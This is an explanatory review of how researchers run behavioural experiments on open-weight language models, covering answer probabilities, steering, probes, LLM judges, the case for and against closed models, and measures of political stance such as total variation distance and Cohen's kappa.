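# Open-weight language models as subjects in behavioural experiments on stance, persona and multi-agent interaction

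## How an experiment on a language model works

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers run behavioural experiments on language models much as psychologists run them on people. They give the model a written question or situation, record what it writes, then change one thing and repeat. Many researchers choose open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, over commercial models available only through a company's website or programming interface. A downloaded model stays the same as long as the researcher keeps the file, and the researcher can read and alter the numbers inside it.

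Some of these experiments concern *stance*, the position that a model's output takes on a contested question. The question may be about politics, AI or the model itself. A stance prompt can be as short as "Should governments license the training of large AI models? Answer Yes or No."

Other experiments concern *persona*, the character the output expresses. This may be either the default assistant, which is the helpful character a chatbot shows when nobody has asked for another, or a character the researcher has induced. A typical prompt would be: "Your neighbour asks to borrow money for the third time this year. What do you tell her?" The researcher runs the prompt once alone and once after the line "You are a generous person who puts others first", then scores each reply for generosity.

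In a *multi-agent* experiment, several running models respond to one another's outputs. One of them might receive this prompt: "You and Agent 2 fish the same lake. If the two of you take more than 100 fish in a round, the stock collapses. Last round Agent 2 took 40. How many will you take?" The 40 has to come from a second model. If the researcher made it up, the experiment has only one agent and measures how a model acts toward an invented partner. The lake example is adapted from a set of six games in Sun and Zhang (2026). *Persona Vectors in Games* used one model, which played Agent 1 and made a single decision in each game. Researchers can learn a good deal about persona from that design, but very little about interaction.

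Words such as "stance" and "persona" are best read as descriptions of text, and using them does not imply that a model has opinions or a character in the human sense. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, similarly treat words such as "learn" and "forget" as convenient shorthand when the subject is a model.

### From text to probabilities, and back to text

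A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Jurafsky and Martin's running example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and has the model compute the probabilities again. This repeats until the program picks a special token that ends the answer. A model produces everything it writes this way, including its verdict on licensing.

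The probabilities start out as scores, or *logits*, one for each token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of 1 on the licensing question, and we ignore every other token. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, which add up to 10.11. The probability of "Yes" is therefore 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73, and the probability of "No" is about 0.27. These are *answer probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to the answers the researcher cares about.

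A chat window shows the chosen word but not the probabilities behind it. The rule for choosing a token from those probabilities is called decoding, and it is set separately. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example, it prints "Yes" every time, and would do the same if the probability of "Yes" were 0.51 or 0.99. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so about 73 runs in 100 would print "Yes". A setting called temperature, τ, changes these probabilities by dividing every score by τ before softmax is applied. At τ = 0.5, the example's scores of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.88. At τ = 2, they become 1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.62. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

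Suppose that rewording a question in an experiment lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.73 to 0.55. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "Yes" both times, so the researcher records no effect. Sampling can reveal the difference, but it takes many draws. With 100 draws, an estimate of 0.73 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A researcher who can read the answer probabilities gets the exact figure from a single computation.

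Asking a model to state its confidence is no substitute for measuring its answer probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the percentage a model writes matches the probability it assigns. Answer probabilities are also limited, because they describe only the next token. If the model would normally open with "That depends", both "Yes" and "No" may be improbable, and the ratio between them describes an answer the model would rarely give.

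### Base models, instruct models and the text around the question

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a well-known failure in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That is a sensible continuation, since one exercise often follows another on a page.

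To get an *instruct model*, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Most of what people recognise as a chatbot's manner comes from these stages, so a researcher who finds a stance or a trait in an instruct model often wants to know whether the base model shows it too.

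Base and instruct models need different input formats. For a base model, the researcher writes the question as part of a document, for instance with "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it, and examines how the model continues the text. An instruct model's later training uses conversations written in a *chat template*, a fixed format that wraps each message in markers showing whether the user or the assistant is speaking. If the researcher omits the template or uses another model's, the input no longer resembles those conversations, and the answers may change for reasons unrelated to the question.

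The template usually begins with a *system prompt*, a text that sets the model's role and tone before the user's first message. Persona experiments often put the character description there. Commercial chat services also use system prompts, sometimes thousands of tokens long, and most providers keep them private.

A prompt changes the text a language model processes and the computation that follows, but not the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the researcher includes the earlier text. A researcher can therefore ask the same model the same question a thousand times without earlier trials affecting later ones, which psychologists cannot do with a human subject.

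### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Michaelov and colleagues define a *closed model* as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The hidden procedure may involve several models, as well as filters, web search and a private system prompt. Some providers return probabilities for the tokens their model has just written, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both several years old, that gives the probability of whichever token the user chooses.

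An *open-weight model* is released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. With these, researchers can obtain the full set of next-token probabilities and every intermediate number in the computation. The Qwen and Gemma families are open-weight, but their developers do not publish the training data. Open-weight releases can also lack other parts. For example, Qwen 3 32B, a popular instruct model, has no public base version.

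Developers of a *fully open model* release the training data, the training code and usually *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, along with the final weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on one such model, lists the earlier OLMo and Pythia as other examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the most thorough recent case. The team made an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first, from the same base model, and published the data and checkpoints for every stage. A researcher can use a release like this to study when a behaviour appeared as well as whether it exists. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families through about twenty checkpoints each.

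Fully open models, whose training data is also public, are a small subset of open-weight models. Most behavioural experiments need only the weights, because they study how a finished model answers a question. A study of where those answers came from may well need the training data too.

### What a researcher can change, and what a researcher can read

The prompt is the simplest thing to change, and researchers can change it for any model, closed or open. A researcher who has the weights can also intervene in the model's internal computation or retrain the model.

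Experiments that intervene inside a model rely on its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes text. Traits often correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space of numbers. Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a *difference of means*, in which they average the activations from responses that show the trait, average those from responses that do not, and subtract the second average from the first.

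A toy case with two numbers per list shows the arithmetic. Let the average activation be (3, 1) for generous replies and (1, 1) for ungenerous ones. The difference is (2, 0). Generosity shows up in the first number, and the second has nothing to do with it. *Steering* adds this direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + β × direction

The coefficient β sets the strength. An activation of (1.5, 1) becomes (3.5, 1) when β is 1, and (−0.5, 1) when β is −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a negative coefficient is meant to suppress the trait. Researchers have to check how well this works for the trait in each experiment. Very large positive or negative coefficients push the activations far from anything that occurred in training, and the text starts to lose coherence.

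In real models the lists contain thousands of numbers, and getting a clean contrast takes some work. Sun and Zhang wanted a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each with five different instructions to answer altruistically and five to answer selfishly. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer read as altruistic and the selfish one did not, and steered the model at layer 20. The filtering matters because subtraction picks up any consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If the altruistic answers also happen to be longer or more polite, the direction will partly reflect length and politeness.

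*Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights. A model fine-tuned on a thousand replies from a generous character will tend to reply that way in every later conversation, even without a system prompt. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on combining the two methods, uses this difference to distinguish early steering work from fine-tuning. A steered model returns to normal as soon as the researcher stops adding the direction, while a fine-tuned model stays changed, perhaps in ways that nobody intended, so a careful researcher keeps the original copy for comparison.

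Researchers can use the text in every experiment, and they can get answer probabilities from the weights as described above. They can also read activations as well as alter them. One method, projection, multiplies an activation by the trait direction, number by number, and adds up the results. In the toy case, the generous average scores 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 and the ungenerous one scores 2. A new reply can be placed on that scale.

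Another is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. In the toy case, a probe could be the rule "Call it generous if the first number is above 2". A successful probe is usually taken to mean that the property is encoded somewhere in the activations, according to course slides from the University of Maryland. But slides from Stanford University note that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself and so find a property the model never encoded. The remedy they give is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and count only how much better it does on the real ones. Even then, a probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it to choose its words. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as steering.

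### Judges and validity

Scoring a paragraph for generosity is harder than counting "Yes" and "No" answers, and human raters are slow and expensive, so many experiments use an *LLM judge*, a second language model with written instructions for scoring. The judge may rate one answer at a time, say from 0 to 100, or pick the better of two. Jurafsky and Martin advise wording those instructions carefully and checking the judge against expert human ratings on a small sample. The judge is often a closed model even when the subject is open. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, helped select the responses that defined altruism and later rated the altruism of the steered model. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this is circular, since any quirk in how the judge scores altruism affects both the selection and the later ratings.

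This is a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a measure captures the property it is named after. It affects even simple designs. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 when asked whether governments should license AI training, and again when asked whether they should be forbidden to. The probability then reflects a tendency to agree rather than a stance on licensing. Access to the weights lets researchers obtain the exact probability, but it doesn't ensure that the probability measures what they intend. Michaelov and colleagues, who recommend using open-weight models wherever they are suitable, acknowledge that openness cannot guarantee a valid measure.

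*External validity* is whether a result holds for models, prompts and settings other than the ones tested. A trait direction found in a model with 7 billion parameters may behave differently in a much larger one, and a choice in a single game against a stranger may not carry over to a long series of games with a known partner. Researchers can test some of this by rewording the prompts and adding models from other families. It is harder to establish whether a finding on downloadable models also holds for the commercial systems most people use, because researchers can repeat only the text-based part of the experiment on those systems.

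## Why researchers choose models with public weights, and the case against

Most people who use a language model use a closed product such as ChatGPT, but many researchers study models with public weights instead. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models create three problems for studies that draw conclusions about how a model will behave in future, not only about what it wrote on one occasion. The provider can change or withdraw the model, nobody outside the company can separate the model from the product built around it, and the provider withholds information that many experiments need.

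### Three problems with closed models

The *versioning problem* arises partly because one name can refer to several versions of a model. When Michaelov and colleagues were writing, "GPT-4o" covered three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. Performance on a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a number was prime differed by as much as 60% between the March 2023 versions and those released three months later. Researchers can't repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that test because neither version of that model is still available.

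Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot in March whether governments should license AI training, asks again with new wording in June, and sees the share of "Yes" answers fall from 73% to 55%. The new wording may have caused the drop, or the provider may have updated the model in May. Running both wordings on the same afternoon makes an update between them much less likely, but anyone who repeats the study a year later may be testing a different system. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so the trials are no longer independent and earlier ones may affect later answers.

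Providers could fix much of this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does so. Researchers can report the version and date they used, but this mainly helps later readers recognise when they should not expect the same result.

Researchers who use an open-weight model have their own copy of the weights. The developer may still replace or withdraw the public version, so it helps to keep the downloaded file and record its source and download date. Hardware, software and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) can also change any model's outputs. Researchers who run the model themselves can report all of these, whereas closed providers rarely disclose them.

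The *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of telling which part of a system produced an answer. Suppose a chatbot declines to take a side on abortion. Its training may have made it neutral, it may be following a hidden system prompt to stay out of politics, or a separate filter may have replaced a partisan answer with a refusal. The refusal looks the same in each case, so a researcher cannot conclude from it that the model itself is neutral.

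Michaelov and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, where a system that can call a calculator does better than its language model alone. Less visible components also affect the output. Providers generally do not state how their products choose tokens from the model's probabilities, and even the APIs that let users adjust this do not offer fully deterministic output. Hidden system prompts add to the uncertainty, because models are very sensitive to small differences in a prompt. Anthropic's chatbot Claude is one of the few products whose developer publishes any part of the system prompt.

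Researchers currently have no reliable way around this. Providers could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let users control every component. With an open-weight model, a researcher can run the model alone, then add a system prompt and measure its effect.

The *information restriction problem* is that a model's text output alone often gives researchers too little information. Michaelov and colleagues describe a story in which a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater instead. Leaves would work as the filling, but water would not. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would have written neither, whereas a researcher using a closed model sees only the word it wrote.

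Asking a model a question tests something different from measuring the probabilities it assigns to text. For example, the most reliable way to test whether a model can write grammatically is to compare the probabilities it assigns to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Showing the model both sentences and asking which is correct tests whether it can answer a question about grammar. Earlier work suggests that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at answering such questions, so using this method could make closed models look better than they are.

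Even when an interface returns some probabilities, the provider does not clearly explain how it calculated them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose internal states users can access. Outside researchers therefore cannot train probes on these models or steer their activations.

### What each research goal requires

How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The table below gives the verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues, with an invented example for each goal.

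| Research goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Show that a chatbot has claimed at least once to be conscious | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that someone can verify | Draft a proof for a mathematician to check | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Measure how often a model favours licensing | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
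| Model comparison | Test whether one model favours licensing more often than another | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Behavioural interpretability | Use a model's answers to work out why it tends to agree with users | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Find the activations that make replies more generous | No | Sometimes; training data or code may also be necessary |

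An existence proof needs only one occurrence. If a chatbot told a user on 3 March that it was conscious, an update by the provider on 4 March does not change that. Using a model to generate solutions is equally safe, because the solution itself is the evidence, whatever produced it. But an existence proof supports very little. Michaelov and colleagues count any statement that attributes a trait to a model as a general claim, so even "this chatbot tends to claim consciousness" falls under evaluation.

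Evaluation assumes that the next run will resemble the last, so versioning alone can undermine it. The table does not list credit assignment here, presumably because a researcher can evaluate a whole product without knowing which part did what. This omission makes the verdict look milder than the argument behind it. Elsewhere in the paper, Michaelov and colleagues also write that text output does not generally provide enough information for evaluation when a researcher wants more than a simple score.

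Comparing products is harder still, because they may differ in their system prompts, filters or access to web search as well as in their models. If product A favours licensing more often than product B, any of these differences could be the cause. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could compare complete products if versions were stable and the researchers made no claim about why the products differed. The stricter verdict in the table applies to claims about the models inside the products.

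Behavioural interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its outputs, and closed models run into all three problems. The "Yes" for open-weight models seems too generous, though. Under the checklist at the end of the same paper, anyone who explains a behaviour, or attributes it to a design choice, should have enough information about the model's design, including its training data, to rule out other causes. Most open-weight releases do not include that information, so a researcher can be confident that Qwen is more agreeable than Gemma without knowing why.

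Mechanistic work needs a model's internal states, so it can't be done on a closed model. With the weights, researchers can find a direction in those states and steer the model along it. Explaining how the direction arose may also require the training data, checkpoints or several training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

Michaelov and colleagues provide a checklist that covers whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether readers can obtain the identical system, and whether the available information supports the claims. They expect a paper that uses an open-weight model to give at least a link and a download date. They advise reviewers to treat unjustified use of closed models as a valid reason to reject a paper.

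### What researchers do with the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what researchers had done with public weights. For each of eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen, it reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. It found 258 cases in which researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. These cases came from 242 separate papers, since some papers appeared under more than one family.

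Miller and colleagues sorted these uses into seven categories and added prompting, which anyone can do without the weights.

| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or architecture | 27% | To a limited extent |
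| Compression | Making a model smaller or less precise to save computing power | 27% | No |
| Modification | Other changes to a model, for example to its safety behaviour | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Extending a model's general knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of models | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different machines | 1% | No |
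| Prompting | Giving inputs and studying outputs | Not counted | Yes |

The shares total more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Miller and colleagues also examined 137 uses of closed models, in 135 separate papers. All 129 that involved GPT-4 or Claude 3 used prompting. The other eight fine-tuned older OpenAI models, and the team had to search for them specifically.

The ability to fine-tune and examine a model matters most for experiments on behaviour. One group in the sample edited individual layers of a model and found that even a minor change to one layer could lead to unaligned answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. They could not have done this through a closed interface. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the main one that Miller and colleagues assessed, accepted a data file of up to 512 megabytes and a few settings. It reported a few measures of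 error and accuracy during training but did not show what had changed inside the model.

These counts do not measure how often behavioural researchers prefer open-weight models. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, since the researchers could have prompted a closed one instead. Many stance experiments only prompt the model. The reasons to use open weights in those experiments are that the model stays fixed, researchers know what else is in the system, and they can get exact answer probabilities.

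CSET classifies prompting as a use that does not require weights because researchers can prompt a model whether or not its weights are public. Michaelov and colleagues ask a different question, whether the results would support a conclusion. The difference matters in one example from the CSET study, in which researchers testing the mathematical ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to use the website. They could enter any problem, but they could not adjust the temperature or find out exactly which version they were testing.

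Psychologists have raised similar concerns about models as research tools. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment accepted by *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use. The same four researchers ran a workshop in February 2026 on analysing text with language models. In its programme, *Ethical and Reproducible use of Large Language Models for Data Analysis*, they warned that psychology lags behind other social sciences in dealing with the risks of commercial models. Two of them also helped write *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues).

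This advice also applies to experiments on models, because the judge is often a closed model. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in Sun and Zhang's study of altruism, other researchers can still steer Qwen in the same way, but they can't score its new replies on the same scale. Publishing the original replies helps, since a later team can at least score old and new ones together with a different judge.

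### The case for closed models

Closed models are more capable, which is one reason to study them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated the gap in May 2026 using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, the best open-weight model lagged by four months and scored 8 points lower (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

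The lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's main criterion is met once the data can't rule out that the open-weight model is as good. If the model must have a strictly higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also says the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and the comparison excludes unreleased models.

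For many behavioural experiments the gap is far wider than four months, because researchers often choose small models that are easy to run. Most of the open-weight models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2 9B scores about 120, below the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores about 126. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152, and GPT-5.5 scores about 158.

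Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model, because the reported results come from systems with all the problems described above. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, also put less weight on benchmarks, and advise social scientists to start with small, open models, prioritise replicability and validate their measures on the task itself.

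That answer works for someone who chooses a model by its leaderboard rank, but not for a researcher studying a behaviour that weaker models cannot produce. In an experiment on whether agents keep promises over fifty rounds of bargaining, a model that loses track of its promises after ten rounds will break them because of poor memory, so the experiment would not measure its tendency to cheat. The capability objection is valid for experiments like this. It matters little for a study that asks for a Yes or No on licensing, which any recent instruct model can give. Even two equally capable models would not be interchangeable, because the index does not measure stance or persona.

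A related objection is that large open-weight models are expensive and difficult to run. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters need about 14 gigabytes of memory, which a single good graphics card can hold. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, needs about 470 gigabytes, which means a server with several expensive cards and someone who knows how to run it. Researchers need only an account to use a closed model. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience matters, particularly to researchers outside computer science.

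Michaelov and colleagues answer that a cheap study is worth little if none of its conclusions are reliable. They also note that free software now handles most of the work of running a model, and that companies rent out access to large open-weight models at low prices. Publicly supported services, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used models. Renting brings back some uncertainty, because different hosts may run the same weights differently.

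These replies mostly address the cost of small models. They are less convincing for the largest models, especially if the experiment involves fine-tuning or running many agents at once. The estimated four-month lag assumes access to the largest models. Kimi K2.6 is free to download, but that does not fully answer the capability objection for a laboratory with one graphics card.

Another objection is that researchers can learn very little about a model's training data from public weights. If a test was in the data, the model may be repeating an answer from it. Miller and colleagues note that none of the eight model families in their study came with public pretraining data. This is a serious problem for experiments borrowed from psychology and economics, because the questionnaires and games are often decades old and widely reproduced online. A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma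 may have a general tendency to cooperate or may be continuing a textbook passage about the game.

Michaelov and colleagues accept this and recommend fully open models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose training data a researcher can search for the test before running it. But few such models exist, so insisting on public data rules out most of the models that behavioural researchers now use. Writing new questions works for any model but is only a partial solution, because a new story built on a famous game may still be recognisable.

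Unknown training data is a good reason to distrust results from open-weight models, but not a reason to prefer closed ones, whose training data is usually secret too. If a closed model's provider trains on users' conversations, the researchers' test questions may end up in the training data. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't send the questions to anyone.

The argument from real-world use is harder to answer. Hundreds of millions of people talk to commercial products that include hidden prompts and filters. To find out whether those people are receiving slanted political advice, researchers should test the product, because removing the prompts and filters would remove part of what they want to measure. An open-weight model run without a system prompt may be easier to study, but perhaps nobody outside the laboratory has used it in that form.

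Michaelov and colleagues largely agree. They write that research on how AI affects people and society should generally use the systems now in use, and should justify that choice explicitly. They make the same exception for possible harms, where a single confirmed case can matter immediately. Their examples include studies of gender bias and of deceptive output in commercial systems.

The versioning problem remains, but it is less serious here. A study of a commercial chatbot's political answers can be read like an opinion poll, as a measurement of one product in a particular month. Researchers can repeat it after each update and report how the answers changed, but they cannot find out why. They can, however, look for the same behaviour in an open-weight model and test possible causes by steering or fine-tuning it. Any cause they find is a plausible explanation for the commercial product's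 behaviour too, though only the company has the access needed to check.

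## Political stance and the effect of how the question is asked

Much of the early work on political stance in language models used an online quiz, the Political Compass Test. Respondents rate 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

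*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force the model to choose one of the test's four answers. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three tested any open models.

The team first gave ten models, six of them open-weight, the statements and the four options without telling them to choose one. The open-weight model Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never chose an option. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 76% of the statements. Two of the researchers read 100 of the answers in which a model chose no option. In 95% of them, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides.

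They then compared multiple choice with free text for Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, using ten wordings in each format and telling the model to take a side in both. The free-text prompts asked for writing such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 sorted the results into agreement, disagreement and neither, and matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 200. The model agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed under most free-text ones on 23 of the 62 statements for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, and no statement showed the reverse pattern.

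A purely political difference would probably not run only from agreement to disagreement. A simpler explanation is that these models tend to agree when they pick from a list, or to disagree when they write an essay, whatever the statement says. About 70% of Mistral's changes on economic statements moved it to the right, but the mix of statements in the quiz could also produce that shift, because no longer agreeing with a left-wing statement counts as a move to the right.

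### Statements from a proper survey

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, criticise the quiz itself. Its makers have published little about how they developed the statements or tested them on people. Some statements are irrelevant to politics, such as one about whether astrology explains things accurately, and others use loaded wording that steers the answer. Faulborn and colleagues therefore added statements from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which social scientists have used for decades, for a total of 89.

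They also had GPT-4 write two new versions of every statement, one with the same meaning and one from the opposite political side. Combining the three versions with ten ways of asking for a response gave 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on 11 models, nine of them open-weight, and collected 88,110 answers.

Their measure starts with the statements that belong to one political side. It takes the share of answers that agree with them and subtracts the share that disagree. The final score combines the results for both sides:

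political bias = (bias toward right-wing statements − bias toward left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, a difference of 0.5. It agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, a difference of −0.1. Its score is (−0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.3, a moderate lean to the left. A model that agreed with 90% of the statements on each side and disagreed with none would score zero. Faulborn and colleagues define ideology as requiring some consistency, so a model that argues for both sides has no measurable lean. The score also accounts for the tendency to agree that may have distorted the earlier results.

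Instruct models still leaned left on this measure, generally more than base models did. But the Political Compass statements exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and the scores were often unstable across prompts. One weakness is the classifier that labelled the free-text answers. To make the classifier accurate enough, the team dropped every answer it labelled with less than 90% confidence, about a third of the data. If the dropped answers were mostly hedged, the remaining ones would make the models look more decided than they were.

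*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the quiz because fixed answers make large comparisons practical, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. It reasonably limits its conclusions to positions on the quiz. But if the questionnaires all make the model choose from a list, agreement between them is weak evidence of how it leans in free text.

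### Measuring the gap between two formats

Counting reversals misses smaller changes. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, used *total variation distance*, which compares the whole distribution of answers in one format with the distribution in the other. For each statement, they worked out the shares of answers that agreed, disagreed or did neither. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares:

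TVD = ½ × (|difference in agree| + |difference in disagree| + |difference in neither|)

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the free-market statement using ten multiple-choice wordings and ten free-text wordings. The model agrees with the statement in eight of the multiple-choice answers and disagrees in two. In the free-text answers, it agrees in three, disagrees in five and takes no side in the other two.

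| | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Free text | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 1.0, so the distance is 0.5. This means half of the answers in one format would have to change category to match the other. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. The researcher then averages the distances over all statements.

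With only ten answers in each format, some distance between the multiple-choice and free-text answers will appear by chance, and mistakes in sorting the free-text answers can add to it. Wright and colleagues sorted these answers with an open-weight Mistral model that was 87% accurate on a test set. A useful check would be to split the multiple-choice answers in half and measure the distance between the halves, since only the distance beyond that can come from the format.

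Wright and colleagues collected 156,240 answers to the Political Compass statements from six open models. They ran the models at 4-bit precision to save memory, so the results may differ at full precision. Most of their prompts told the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an 18-year-old or someone on the far right. When the persona changed, the open model OLMo changed its multiple-choice answers less than the other models did, but its answers generally differed much more between question formats. A model that seems stable when the persona changes can therefore still be very unstable when the format changes.

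The distance was much lower for left-wing personas in all six models. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lean left by default. They also found that models often gave the same justifications under opposing personas, which a forced-choice question would not have shown. On social values, 32 recurring arguments appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right prompts, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than legal substances.

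### Agreement between differently worded instructions

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 open and closed models on questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. The standard prompt told the model to pretend to be a US voter and answer "Support" or "Oppose". The team then changed this instruction in five ways and used *Cohen's kappa* to measure how consistent each model's answers were.

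Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model is asked about 100 policies in two different wordings. Under each wording it supports 60 and opposes 40, and it gives the same answer both times for 80 of the policies. Two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

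The table compares GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the company's closed GPT-4o. Three of the prompt changes kept the voter role but used "imagine", "state" or "indicate" in the instruction. Another removed the role, and the last asked the model to answer as a language model. Refusals and other unusable answers counted as a third category.

| Instruction compared with the standard prompt | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-4o |
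|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" | 0.760 | 0.952 |
| "State" | 0.626 | 0.976 |
| "Indicate" | 0.689 | 0.951 |
| Average of these three | 0.692 | 0.960 |
| No pretending | 0.490 | 0.883 |
| Answer as a language model | 0.307 | 0.817 |

GPT-OSS 120B looks far less stable, but most of the difference comes from refusals rather than from switching sides. When it was told to answer as a language model, only 61% of the questions had a usable "Support" or "Oppose" under both prompts. On those questions its kappa was 0.837, close to GPT-4o's 0.867.

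The gap also does not reflect a general difference between open and closed models. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.940 over the three verb changes, while the closed GPT 5.4 Nano averaged 0.607.

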